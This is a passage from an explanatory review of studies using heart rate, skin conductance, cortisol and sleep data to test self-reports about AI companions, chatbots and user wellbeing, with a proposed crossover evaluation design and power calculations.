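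Mental effort is another possible explanation. In Nanyang Technological University's *What our body's response reveals about AI in the classroom* (2025), three of the researchers explain that the chatbot used Socratic questioning, asking students questions instead of giving them answers. Conversations with it were less polite and contained more about the topic. Students may have had to think harder, and the difficulty of the task may have discouraged some of them. Several students still preferred the chatbot because they felt less judged.

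A teacher who is good at encouraging students is also a demanding standard for any chatbot. The result might have been different with an untrained person or a chatbot designed to encourage.

In the second, much larger experiment, Proctor, Birmingham and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 297 people to talk with a human, talk with a chatbot based on a language model, or take part in a control condition. The team, based mainly at Brigham Young University, reported the results in a conference abstract, *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*. Heart rate variability fell in both kinds of conversation, but self-reported loneliness fell more and feelings of connection rose more when people talked with a human than when they talked with the chatbot.

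Many researchers would read a fall in heart rate variability as a sign of stress, which would mean that both conversations were bad for people, even though the human one left them less lonely. Proctor and colleagues propose instead that conversation puts a short-term demand on the body, which they call "social activation energy", and that human conversation makes up for this with a greater psychological reward.

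A simpler explanation for the fall in heart rate variability is that speaking, typing and thinking of replies all affect breathing and the heart. A control group that read a dull text aloud, or typed one out, would help to separate the effect of socialising from the effect of producing words. If heart rate variability fell just as much in that group, there would be little need to propose a separate effect of socialising.

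The self-reports also differ from those in an earlier experiment by De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in which loneliness fell about as much after a chat with a bot as after a chat with a person. The two experiments used different chatbots, people and procedures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But it's still unclear, even from self-reports, how chatbots compare with humans, and the fall in heart rate variability with both partners doesn't make it clearer.

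In the third experiment, *Do LLMs Outperform Human Agents in Anxiety Symptom Alleviation?*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made participants anxious and then had an AI agent or an untrained human try to calm them by talking or telling jokes. The AI agents did better overall. With them, heart rate fell by 10 or more beats a minute and skin conductance responses fell by four to six a minute. The effects of the human helpers varied more.

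These are large changes. A drop of ten beats a minute is about what happens when a person sits down, and it is two or three times as large as most emotional effects in the laboratory. People at rest typically produce one to three spontaneous SCRs a minute, so the participants must have been well above that level when the calming began. Much of the fall was probably recovery from the anxiety that the researchers had just induced, and a comparison group that sat quietly after the same induction would show how much.

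If both groups were equally anxious at the start, recovery alone would not explain why people calmed down more with AI. But the human helpers may have slowed recovery, rather than the AI speeding it up. It can be awkward when an untrained stranger tries to cheer you up, and people may speak more or manage their expressions more carefully in front of another person. If this explanation is right, the AI's advantage would shrink or disappear in a comparison with a close friend or a therapist.

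Wang and colleagues describe the falls as a physiological reduction in anxiety and call heart rate and SCR frequency their most reliable biomarkers. But responding reliably to an anxiety test does not make a biomarker a measure of how anxious someone feels. To claim that AI relieves the symptoms of anxiety better than people do, researchers would need to show that participants also felt better.

Taken at face value, the three results show that the heart is more active with a chatbot than with a teacher, that heart rate variability falls with both chatbots and humans, and that AI calms the body more than untrained humans do. These results may all be correct, because the human partner was a professional in one experiment and an amateur in another, and brainstorming for an essay is a different task from recovering after a fright. None of them shows whether AI is generally more or less stressful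 than people.

### Bad news from a supposed AI doctor

Another study comparing artificial agents with humans measured cortisol, a hormone the body releases under stress. In *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026) asked 163 healthy volunteers to act out receiving a positive genetic test for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. They received the news from a human doctor in person, a human doctor on video, a text chatbot or an animated avatar. Hidden researchers controlled the chatbot and the avatar, and all four followed the same script.

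Stress ratings averaged 52.05 with the supposed AI doctors and 63.50 with the human ones (p = 0.004), although the team had predicted that the AI doctors would cause more stress. Cortisol, measured in five saliva samples, fell over time in every group. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the decline was about one and a half times as steep with the AI doctors (p = 0.009).

So the physical measurements and the participants' reports agreed, at least for the averages of large groups. The agreement was weaker when the researchers looked at the four doctors separately. Only the avatar group's cortisol fell significantly faster than that of the group who met a doctor in person (p = 0.046), and this difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and smoking (p = 0.107).

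People may also have been calmer with the AI doctors because they took the situation less seriously. Participants who rated the consultation as more credible reported more stress. Among people who met the doctor in person, a credibility rating ten points higher was associated with about five more points of stress. The average credibility rating was 46.70 with the human doctors and 38.34 with the AI doctors. That gap could have been due to chance, but if it was real, it might account for roughly 4 points of the 11-point difference in stress.

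Attention could also have played a part. The chatbot group answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions about the consultation correctly, compared with 93% to 96% in the other groups. A person who reads bad news without taking it all in may be less upset by it. Low stress in someone using an AI companion could similarly mean that the conversation comforted them or that it didn't engage them.

Humans chose the replies in every condition of the experiment, so the difference in stress did not come from better or worse answers by a machine. The belief that the doctor was an AI could explain the difference, but the AI doctors also differed from the human ones in their faces, voices and use of text. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people feel less judged by a machine, which matches what some of the students in Singapore said about their chatbot.

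The sessions took place between May and October 2022, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a fluent conversation. People who now talk to one every day might react differently. Cortisol also changes too slowly to replace heart rate or EDA. Salivary levels usually peak about 20 minutes or more after a stressful event, so they could help compare whole sessions with a companion but could not show how a user reacted to a particular message.

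### The missing evidence on established users

None of these experiments recorded people with a companion they already knew. As of December 2026, a limited search of research databases and news coverage found no study of heart rate or EDA in established users of a commercial AI companion, though one may exist. The published evidence on how the body responds to artificial agents comes overwhelmingly from people meeting an unfamiliar one.

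The closest equivalent may be research on Paro, a robot shaped like a baby seal that responds to people and gives off warmth. Loveys and colleagues cite trials with older adults in which Paro reduced loneliness, pulse rate and blood pressure. But Paro doesn't hold conversations, and people usually stroke it while sitting down. Gentle touch, warmth and rest, which a chatbot on a phone doesn't provide, could each lower the pulse.

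*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) surveyed 303 users of AI companions, 110 of whom then talked once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot. Participants' opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of Study Bot. The study relied on questionnaires, but experience with a companion could similarly affect bodily signals. If a Replika user's heart sped up during a chat with a laboratory chatbot, the cause might partly be expectations formed over months with Replika.

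Scaling the existing results up or down can't correct for familiarity, because fading novelty should weaken some responses while growing attachment may strengthen others. A user might barely respond to a greeting that once seemed remarkable, but respond strongly when the companion mentions something they shared a year ago.

The conversations in these studies also differ from those at home. Researchers gave participants a list of questions, a set of pictures, an essay to plan or a diagnosis to hear. Users at home choose when to talk, what to talk about and when to stop, and many talk because they are lonely, bored or upset. A participant who must keep talking to Holly until the time is up may show signs of strain that would not appear at home, where the same person would have closed the app.

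## Can signals from a conversation say anything about wellbeing?

A skin conductance response usually fades within seconds, and heart rate often settles within minutes after a chat ends. Loneliness, dependence on a companion and time spent with other people change over weeks, mostly outside the conversations. Even a sensor that measured affect perfectly during every conversation would therefore miss much of what an evaluator needs to know about wellbeing.

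### A few minutes out of a month

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, or 0.55% of a 16-hour waking day. Even someone who chats with a companion for two hours a day spends seven-eighths of their waking time away from it.

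The outcomes also differ in kind from anything that happens during a chat. Dependence shows mainly when the companion is unavailable. *How AI Companionship Develops* includes a questionnaire item on whether users could see themselves feeling bad if they had to go without their companion for some time. A sensor that records only during chats can't record users in that situation, or whether they went to a dinner with friends or decided not to go.

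Research on social robots has a similar split. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* describes two studies. In one, a brief session with Paro, the robot seal, reduced bodily stress. In the other, adults who met the robot Pepper ten times over five weeks became less lonely. Because the studies involved different people and robots, they can't show whether the people whose bodies calm down most in a session are the ones who become less lonely.

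### Mood and loneliness can change separately

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) studied 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, they texted another student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a brief journal entry. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. But after two weeks, chatting with Sam had reduced loneliness no more than journaling had. Only the students who texted another student had become less lonely.

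The comparison may have favoured the human partners. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the paired students had met briefly face to face before they started texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Most of the students were also not very lonely at the start, which left little room for improvement. Even so, if a sensor had detected the relief that Sam brought, an evaluator would have been wrong to take it as a sign of falling loneliness.

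Zhao and colleagues found the reverse in their trial of 625 ChatGPT users. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks than among those who gave them up for one day, but there was no significant effect on emotional state. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result may not apply to companions. It also shows another limit of recording conversations, because loneliness fell in the two-week group while these people had no conversations with AI to record.

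*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that measured both momentary affect and slower-changing outcomes in the same people. In the study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make some versions act warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. Participants rated their valence and arousal before and after each chat.

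The warm versions left people feeling about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than the cold ones did, but this benefit shrank over the month. Felt arousal declined with every version. Sadness about conversations ending rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. So even a sensor that tracked felt arousal perfectly would have shown a weakening response while attachment grew.

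After four weeks, the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any real effect was probably very small. The warm versions also had no clear effect on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Compared with people who discussed politics, those who discussed emotional topics found their conversations more likeable and engaging at first but ended the month in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations).

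Kirk and colleagues also checked self-reported attachment against behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had rated their sadness about parting at 65.6 out of 100, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't. Some people may say goodbye out of politeness, but the choice is still more direct evidence of attachment than a heart rate reading, because it concerns the loss of the chatbot.

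Longer studies have had mixed results on whether better moods last. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved students' emotional and general wellbeing. The comparison group did not get the app, so some of the benefit could have come from students expecting it to help. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave their comparison group word games instead. For three weeks, 183 people either chatted with Replika or played the games for ten minutes a day, and the study found no overall effect on social health or relationships.

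### Dependence and time with other people

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. With daily use held constant, people who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier afterwards than those who had open-ended ones, but less dependent on the chatbot. An evaluator who treated calm during the chats as a sign of general benefit would therefore have been misled about either loneliness or dependence.

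Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly, but so did time spent socialising. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who chatted for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so a bad month may have led some to chat more.

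A longer study suggests how heavy use might reduce wellbeing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The researchers estimated the size of this indirect link by multiplying two standardised coefficients:

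−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If the links are causal, use that was one standard deviation more intensive would therefore lower wellbeing by about 0.02 standard deviations through reduced human contact, which is a tiny effect. According to the abstract, lower in-person contact mainly explained the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but the remaining direct link was larger, at −0.06, though not statistically significant. The researchers also measured human contact only at the second survey, along with wellbeing. People may instead have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot because they felt low.

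The published accounts of these studies describe questionnaires, interviews, usage records and message logs, but no heart rate or EDA. Sensors worn during the chats might have shown whether bodily responses weakened over time, but they would not have shown how often participants saw other people, whether they missed the chatbot, or whether they had as much company as they wanted.

### Four weeks with a ring

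One longer study did record physiological data. In *MEM-STRESS*, published in November 2026, 60 adults from a university community used a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. Thirty of them wore an Oura ring, which sent data on their sleep, heart rate and activity to the chatbot. The chatbot compared each day with the person's usual pattern and used the differences to personalise its advice. The other 30 used a chatbot that remembered only previous conversations, and the study collected no ring data from them.

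The researchers assigned people to groups based partly on which flyer each person had answered and whether a ring was available, not at random. People drawn to a study that offered a smart ring may differ from those who answered a flyer about a chatbot alone.

Among ring wearers, heart rate averaged 76.4 beats a minute during chats, compared with 80.7 in the hour before and 80.4 in the hour after. The lower rate could reflect a calming effect, but it could also come from sitting down. If standing raises heart rate by ten beats a minute, someone who stood for 40% of the surrounding hours would average four beats a minute more in those hours than during a seated chat.

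Missing data could also produce the difference. The ring provided heart rate during only 107 chats, compared with 290 of the hours before and 290 of the hours after. Suppose half the readings from the hours before come from participants whose heart rate is always 72, and half from participants whose heart rate is always 88, so the average is 80. If three-quarters of the readings during chats come from the first group, the average during chats is 76, although nobody's heart rate has changed. The researchers did not pair the readings or adjust them for activity, and they do not attribute the lower heart rate to the chatbot.

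As a measure of slower change, participants completed a ten-item questionnaire about how stressful and uncontrollable their lives had felt, scored from 0 to 40. The ring group's average fell from 23.9 to 20.5, or 14.2%, and the other group's fell from 22.4 to 21.6, or 3.6%. The modelled difference between the groups was 2.3 points over twelve sessions, with a confidence interval from 4.8 points in favour of the ring group to 0.1 against it, which is not quite statistically significant. The ring group also started higher, so some of its fall may have been a return to normal after an unusually stressful time.

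With 30 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.74 standard deviations or more, so the result doesn't settle whether the ring data helped. Participants also completed the later questionnaires straight after a chat, so a brief good mood could have lowered their scores, even though the questionnaires cover the past few weeks.

Participants also rated their affect before and after each chat. At the start of the study, a chat with the chatbot that had no ring data raised valence by about 0.8 points on a nine-point scale. According to the researchers' model, the gain had grown to about 1.5 points twelve sessions later. It grew because people rated their valence about 0.7 points lower before the chats than they had at the start, while their ratings after the chats hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only at the gain might wrongly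 conclude that the chatbot was becoming more helpful.

Participants gave the first rating just after recalling a recent source of stress, so it may not represent their usual mood. Perhaps they chose more upsetting events as they got used to the chatbot. A larger improvement during a chat can mean that the user started out feeling worse. A larger drop in heart rate can mean the same, because heart rate has further to fall when someone starts out agitated.

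Such a study would be most useful here if it tested whether the people whose heart rate fell most during chats also became less stressed over the four weeks. The available data are hardly enough to test this, since 107 usable chats among 30 people is fewer than four each on average.

### Resting heart rate, variability and sleep

Measures taken over whole days or nights seem to match wellbeing better than a recording of one chat. A ring can measure heart rate, RMSSD and sleep every night for months, while the user is not typing, talking or trying to impress a researcher. *MEM-STRESS* cites earlier work linking lower heart rate variability to stress and to difficulty regulating emotions. It also cites evidence that stress and sleep affect each other, and that sleep data from a ring are related to how stressed first-year students say they are.

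These links mostly concern stress, only one part of wellbeing. A person can be lonely without being very stressed, or overworked but happy. Differences in age, fitness and medication also make it hard to judge wellbeing by comparing one person's resting heart rate or RMSSD with another's. A user with an RMSSD of 20 ms may be doing better than one with 35 ms.

Comparing people with their own past removes stable differences, and averaging many nights removes much of the noise. Suppose that a user's nightly RMSSD has a standard deviation of 8 ms, and an evaluator compares the 28 nights before they start using a companion with 28 nights after. If the nights are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

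8 × √(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 2.1 ms

A change of more than about 4 ms would then be unlikely to arise by chance. But a new antidepressant, a winter cold, a new exercise routine or less alcohol could each cause a real change over the same period. More nights of data make the estimate more precise without showing what caused the change.

*MEM-STRESS* illustrates both problems. Across 959 days of data, ring wearers' daily heart rate fell slightly as they completed more sessions (correlation −.07). Squaring the correlation shows that this trend could account for about 0.5% of the variation in the ranked readings. After the first sessions, the ring classified more minutes as "high stress", but also more as "high recovery". The researchers suggest the ring may still have been learning each wearer's normal range. The ring recorded heart rate variability only during sleep, so the study could not show how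 variability changed during chats.

Sleep is a better indicator of wellbeing than the other two, because sleeping badly is a problem in itself, even when it doesn't reflect a person's mood. Companions can also affect sleep directly, for instance when a user stays up until two in the morning to finish a conversation. But the ring and the chatbot sometimes got sleep wrong. One participant complained that the chatbot had called their sleep bad after they had slept well and the ring had given them a high score. Almost half of the ring wearers reported some problem with the sensor or tracking. The designers had told the chatbot to trust people's own accounts when the data disagreed, which is sensible for evaluators too.

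### A user who is calmer after every chat

Suppose Nadia talks to a companion for twenty minutes every evening, and it reliably calms her. Over eight weeks, she gradually stops going out. The table gives invented results for her first and eighth weeks.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate during a chat (beats a minute) | −5 | −5 |
| Skin conductance responses per minute, start and end of chat | 5, then 2 | 5, then 2 |
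| Pleasantness before and after a chat (1 to 9) | 4, then 6 | 4, then 6 |
| RMSSD during sleep (ms) | 30 | 35 |
| Sleep per night (hours) | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Evenings with friends | 3 | 1 |
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Expected distress without the companion (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Everything recorded during the chats is the same in both weeks, and Nadia's ratings of her feelings agree with the sensors. An evaluator would be right to say that the companion calms her, but would learn nothing about her growing loneliness. Her overnight measurements misleadingly improve. Because she no longer goes out, she drinks less and goes to bed earlier, which improves her sleep and RMSSD.

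Her mood ratings aren't wrong, and they matter because mood is part of wellbeing. If each chat makes her feel two points better for eighty minutes, counting the hour afterwards, it raises her average for a sixteen-hour day by 0.17 points. If she has also lost two three-hour evenings a week with friends, each of which would have been two points more pleasant than staying at home, her weekly average falls by 0.11 points. Her average mood is then slightly better than without the companion, but she is lonelier because she has less company than she wants.

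The calming effect may even be part of the problem. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that a good experience of support from AI makes people more likely to choose AI instead of a person the next time. If so, each chat that helps Nadia makes her a little less likely to call a friend. But another user, Omar, might feel just as calm after his chats and then find it easier to call his brother. His heart rate and skin conductance during the chats could be identical to hers, so nobody could tell from those recordings which of them was becoming isolated.

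The questionnaires would distinguish Nadia from Omar, but they would not show that the companion caused her loneliness. If her two closest friends had moved away in the third week, her results could look the same, and the companion might have kept her from becoming even lonelier.

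## How would an evaluation have to be designed for the signals to test self-report?

Nadia's loneliness could have come from her companion or from her friends moving away. An experiment can separate such causes by randomly assigning which companion each person uses and when.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an emotionally engaging feature, personal memory, makes chats with a companion more stirring, and whether to believe users who say it does. With this feature, the companion asks how Tuesday's job interview went and says it had been hoping for good news. A plain version runs on the same language model and is just as polite, but never brings up past conversations or expresses feelings about them.

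### The same users with both versions

Each user uses one version at home for two weeks, visits the laboratory, then switches to the other version for two weeks and visits again. The order of the versions is random. The weeks at home let some of the novelty wear off and give the companion past conversations to draw on.

Order can affect ratings even within one session. In *Sensed but Not Told*, the virtual-reality study of persuasion, negative affect on a short form of PANAS averaged 15.50 in the first two conversations and 13.15 in the last two. The decline was gradual, and the researchers think people were probably just getting used to the situation. If everyone in the companion experiment used the engaging version last, a decline like this would look like an effect of that version.

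Randomizing the order of the versions doesn't remove carry-over. A user who has grown attached to a companion with a memory may then find the plain version cold, whereas a user who starts with the plain version hasn't yet used the other one. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the two versions in the first period only, though that comparison is much less sensitive because it is between different people.

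At each visit, the user rests for five minutes, chats with an ordinary chatbot for five minutes about a neutral topic, planning the week's meals, and then talks to the companion for fifteen minutes. Electrodes on the sole of one foot, where Cuve and colleagues recorded skin responses, measure electrodermal activity and leave both hands free to type. A chest recording gives heart rate. Both visits take place at the same time of day, in the same room and chair.

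The neutral chat shows how much of the response comes from reading and typing. The figures in this invented example are one user's skin conductance level in µS.

| Version | Rest | Neutral chat | Companion chat | Companion minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Plain | 7.0 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 0.4 |

The raw level was 1.5 µS lower with the memory feature, perhaps because the electrodes made poorer contact that day. Once the level during each day's neutral chat was subtracted, the response to the companion was 0.4 µS higher with the feature. The neutral chat always comes before the companion so that strong feelings about the companion can't affect it. Tiredness or drying electrode gel may therefore affect the two chats differently, but the difference should be the same at both visits and cancel out when the versions are compared.

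Both companion chats should also have the same length, number of turns and mode (typing or speech). This takes some effort because changing one part of a chatbot tends to alter others. *Sensed but Not Told* varied only whether the chatbot received data from the user's body, with instructions for using them. When it did, 67.9% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% when it didn't, and conversations were 0.77 turns shorter on average. An evaluator could reduce the effect of such differences by analysing only the seconds when the user is reading a message and hasn't begun to type.

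### Predictions to fix in advance

Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator should publish a dated plan that names one main sensor measure and one main rating. With ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level by luck.

The main EDA measure could be the average size of the skin conductance response after a companion message, counting no response as zero. The plan should state the smallest rise that counts as a response, the time window after each message, how to handle people whose skin hardly responds, and when to discard a bad recording. Heart rate can be a secondary measure, because the evidence that it follows felt arousal is weaker.

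The main rating should be felt arousal, the part of the user's report that EDA has some chance of testing. The scale needs careful wording. *MEM-STRESS* used an arousal scale that ran from calm to tense instead of from calm to excited, so a delighted user might have given a low score. Pleasantness needs a separate scale, and the plan should say that EDA will not be used to confirm pleasantness ratings.

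The plan also needs to predict the direction of the effect, for example that memory will raise both arousal ratings and skin responses. The results can contradict that prediction. If the evaluator predicts only that the signals will differ, they can interpret a rise as excitement and a fall as comfort, and almost any result will seem to support what users reported.

### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, a comparison of two separate groups needs roughly this many people in each:

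people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a d of 0.33, the size of the effect that Holly's emotional voice had on EDA, the formula gives 144 people per group, or 288 in total.

When the same people use both versions, the formula becomes:

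people = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.33 would then require only 72 people. But 0.33 is optimistic, because published effects tend to be larger than true ones. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would require 196.

The d in this second formula is divided by the standard deviation of people's changes between visits, not by the spread between people. The two versions of d are equal only if scores at the two visits correlate at .5. If they correlate at .8, a between-group d of 0.2 becomes a within-person d of 0.32, and 79 participants would be enough. An evaluator can estimate the correlation from a small pilot study.

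The companion experiment needs more than 196 people for two reasons. First, it has two main outcomes, and if each has an 80% chance of showing a real effect, the chance that both do is 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Second, the evaluator may need to conclude that something did not change, and a non-significant result isn't enough for that. A better rule is to conclude "no change" only if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. If the true difference is zero, the study needs about 263 people to have an 80% chance of meeting that rule. With 263 people, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 is about 90% for each outcome and 81% for both.

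These are people with usable data from both visits. If the study lost sensor files at the same rate as Loveys and colleagues (25 of 195), about 76% of participants would have two usable recordings, so it would need 346 people. If one in ten also dropped out during the four weeks, the evaluator would have to recruit about 385.

Recording at home with a ring would lose far more data. *MEM-STRESS* had heart rate for only 107 of 386 completed sessions. If data were missing at random at that rate, the evaluator would need about 3,400 people to get 263 with data from both of two chosen chats.

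Saffaryazdi and colleagues tested their empathetic agent on 23 people. A study of that size has 80% power only for within-person differences of about 0.58 or more. It can detect a large effect, but a null result would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

### Four possible outcomes

In this table, "rises" means the confidence interval lies above zero, and "no change" means it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. With 263 people, an average increase between about 0.08 and 0.12 would meet neither condition, and the evaluator should call the result inconclusive.

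| Arousal ratings | EDA | What the evaluator can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rises | Memory changes both what users report and how their bodies respond. Politeness alone can't explain the result. | Whether users enjoyed it, and whether feeling or closer attention raised EDA |
| Rise | No change | Memory changes what users report. Any average effect on EDA is small. | Whether users exaggerated, or felt something that barely affects the skin |
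| No change | Rises | Memory affects the body in some way that the average rating does not reflect. | Whether the cause was surprise, effort or an emotion that users didn't report |
| No change | No change | Any average effect on either measure is small. | Whether some users reacted strongly in opposite directions, and whether memory affects loneliness over months |

If ratings and EDA both rise, the result supports the users' reports, but the agreement could be a coincidence. Politeness might have raised the ratings while curiosity raised EDA. The evaluator can test this by looking at individual messages. Coincidence becomes less likely if the same users' skin responds more to the remembered details they rate as more stirring.

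Evaluators are most tempted to accuse users of flattery when results fall in the second row. That accusation requires at least a working sensor, so each visit should end with a sudden noise or a sharp breath to check that the user's skin can still respond. Even if it does, low agreement between feelings and signals is normal in honest people. To test for flattery directly, the evaluator could tell a random half of the users that the company will read their answers and the other half that it never will, provided both statements are true.

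None of the four outcomes shows whether the feature made users feel better or worse. For example, a companion that brought up a painful memory every evening could also produce the outcome in the first row.

### Recording the muscles of the face

Small electrodes on the cheek and above the eyebrow can pick up activity in the muscles used to smile and frown, even when the movement is too slight to see. In *Read My Face*, Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues (2020) recorded activity in both muscles and skin conductance while 43 students looked at 60 pictures for three seconds each. They also filmed the students' faces and analysed the video with commercial software. The students rated each picture when they saw it a second time.

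The researchers subtracted frowning activity from smiling activity to get one score. They then averaged every measure across the students and correlated the averages over the 60 pictures.

| Measure | Correlation with pleasantness ratings | Correlation with arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling minus frowning activity | .78 | −.27 |
| Skin conductance | −.13 | .40 |
| Video software's valence score | .63 | −.02 |

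Facial muscle activity followed pleasantness and skin conductance followed arousal, so the two recordings complement each other. The video score did nearly as well as the facial electrodes overall, mainly because it distinguished pleasant pictures from the rest. Among the unpleasant pictures alone, the video score was not clearly related to the ratings (−.07), but the electrode recordings were (.58). An evaluator who relied on a webcam could therefore miss the difference between a message that a user mildly disliked and one that upset them.

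The correlations would be much lower for a single user, because averaging across people reduces noise. If the pictures explained only 5% of the variation in one student's readings, they would explain 69% of the variation in the average of 43 students. The method is therefore better suited to comparing two versions across hundreds of users than to judging how a single user feels.

Conversation also makes facial recordings harder to interpret. Speaking moves the cheeks, so the recordings work better in typed chats. People smile out of politeness as well as pleasure, and may smile back at a smiling avatar. The electrodes may make users conscious of their faces. Höfling and colleagues excluded people who had beards or wore glasses, which would rule out many companion users.

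### Ratings, choices and other people's observations

An evaluator could also learn about valence by asking the user about particular moments. After the chat, software could pick the four companion messages followed by the largest skin responses, mix them with four others of similar length, and show all eight to the user. The user would rate how pleasant and how stirring each message was, without knowing which four were picked for their skin responses. Without the other four, the evaluator couldn't tell whether strong responses went with different feelings from weak ones.

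Such ratings are mainly useful for explaining sensor readings. They should supply information that the sensors lack, since Hoemann and colleagues found that similar heart activity came with widely different valence ratings. But they are still self-report, and loyalty to a companion can affect ratings of single messages as well as of the whole chat.

Evaluators can check users' self-reports against their behaviour without asking another question, but not every behaviour reflects pleasure. Chat length is a poor measure because a manipulative farewell from the companion can keep people talking without making them enjoy it more. It would be better to let users choose, a day after the second visit, which version to keep for another two weeks. The delay gives any suspense from the last conversation time to fade, and users have a reason to choose carefully because they will keep the version they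 pick. Charging a small part of the study payment for one version would also show how much users want it.

In Kirk and colleagues' study, users' choice to say goodbye to the chatbot agreed with the sadness they reported. But both measures concerned attachment, and a user can be strongly attached to a companion that makes them unhappy. A choice shows what users want, and a dependent user may want something that is bad for them.

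The last addition is a weekly questionnaire for someone close to the user, such as a partner or flatmate. This person can notice whether the user is more cheerful, cancels plans or sleeps badly, though they can't know how a particular message felt. Their answers are most useful for assessing wellbeing, which the laboratory visits barely measure.

The evidence for this addition is indirect. In the studies that Mauss and colleagues reviewed, observers' ratings of people's expressions agreed well with self-report during a film but hardly at all during a talk with a stranger. Someone who has known the user for years can draw on more than facial expressions, but their opinions can also bias their answers. A husband who resents the companion, for example, may report harm whatever its effect. If he doesn't know which version his wife is using, his resentment should affect his answers about both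 versions about equally, and the difference between them will still be informative.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that are meant to measure the same thing. In the table from Höfling and colleagues' study, for example, facial muscle activity correlated with ratings of pleasantness. An evaluation also needs discriminant validity, which means that measures of different things don't correlate too closely. The table shows this too, since skin conductance had little relation to pleasantness. If skin conductance had correlated strongly with everything, the evaluator would suspect that all the measures were picking up something else, such as how closely people were paying attention.

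Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a feature pleases users, and that facial recordings, choices and a partner's observations each give a result that is twice as likely if it does as if it doesn't. If the methods' errors are independent, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the methods all share one source of error, the evaluator may have learned little more than from one result alone, which would give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

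Self-report and the measures used to check it can share errors, which are easy to overlook. A partner who says the companion has helped the user may only be repeating what the user told them. Loyalty might lead a user both to rate the companion highly and to keep it. Facial recordings are less exposed to that bias, but people can still smile on purpose.

### Companions that read the same signals

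The design assumes that the companion has no access to the user's heart rate or EDA. Several recent agents have that access, which can undermine the comparison in different ways.

In the simplest case, the agent tells users what the sensor found. The *MEM-STRESS* chatbot mentioned physical activity in 71.8% of sessions with ring wearers, sleep in 68.0% and heart rate in 45.0%. The ring wearers also used more words about the body than the comparison group (1.76% of their words against 1.45%). One anxious participant wrote, "I felt my heartbeat slow down," after the chatbot had told them that their body showed signs of activation and had suggested an exercise. The report may well be true, but once a chatbot has directed a user's attention to their heart, the user's report and the heart recording are no longer independent evidence.

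Collecting self-reports before participants see their physiological results can prevent some of this. *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction* (Dongre, Behravan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in which eight students wore a wristband through a working day. In the evening they filled in a stress questionnaire, and then a chatbot told them the stress level its classifier had predicted. Some were surprised because the prediction was the opposite of what they expected. If they had heard it first, they might have changed their answers to match.

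An agent can also adapt without telling the user. In a technical demonstration rather than a user study, Gellisch and Burr (2025), *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, connected a chest strap to GPT-4 and updated measures of heart rate variability every five seconds. Saffaryazdi and colleagues' empathetic agent updated its face every five seconds, using the previous 20 seconds of brain, pulse and skin recordings. Because the user's signals shape what such an agent does, the evaluator can't treat a later change in EDA as a response to the conversation alone.

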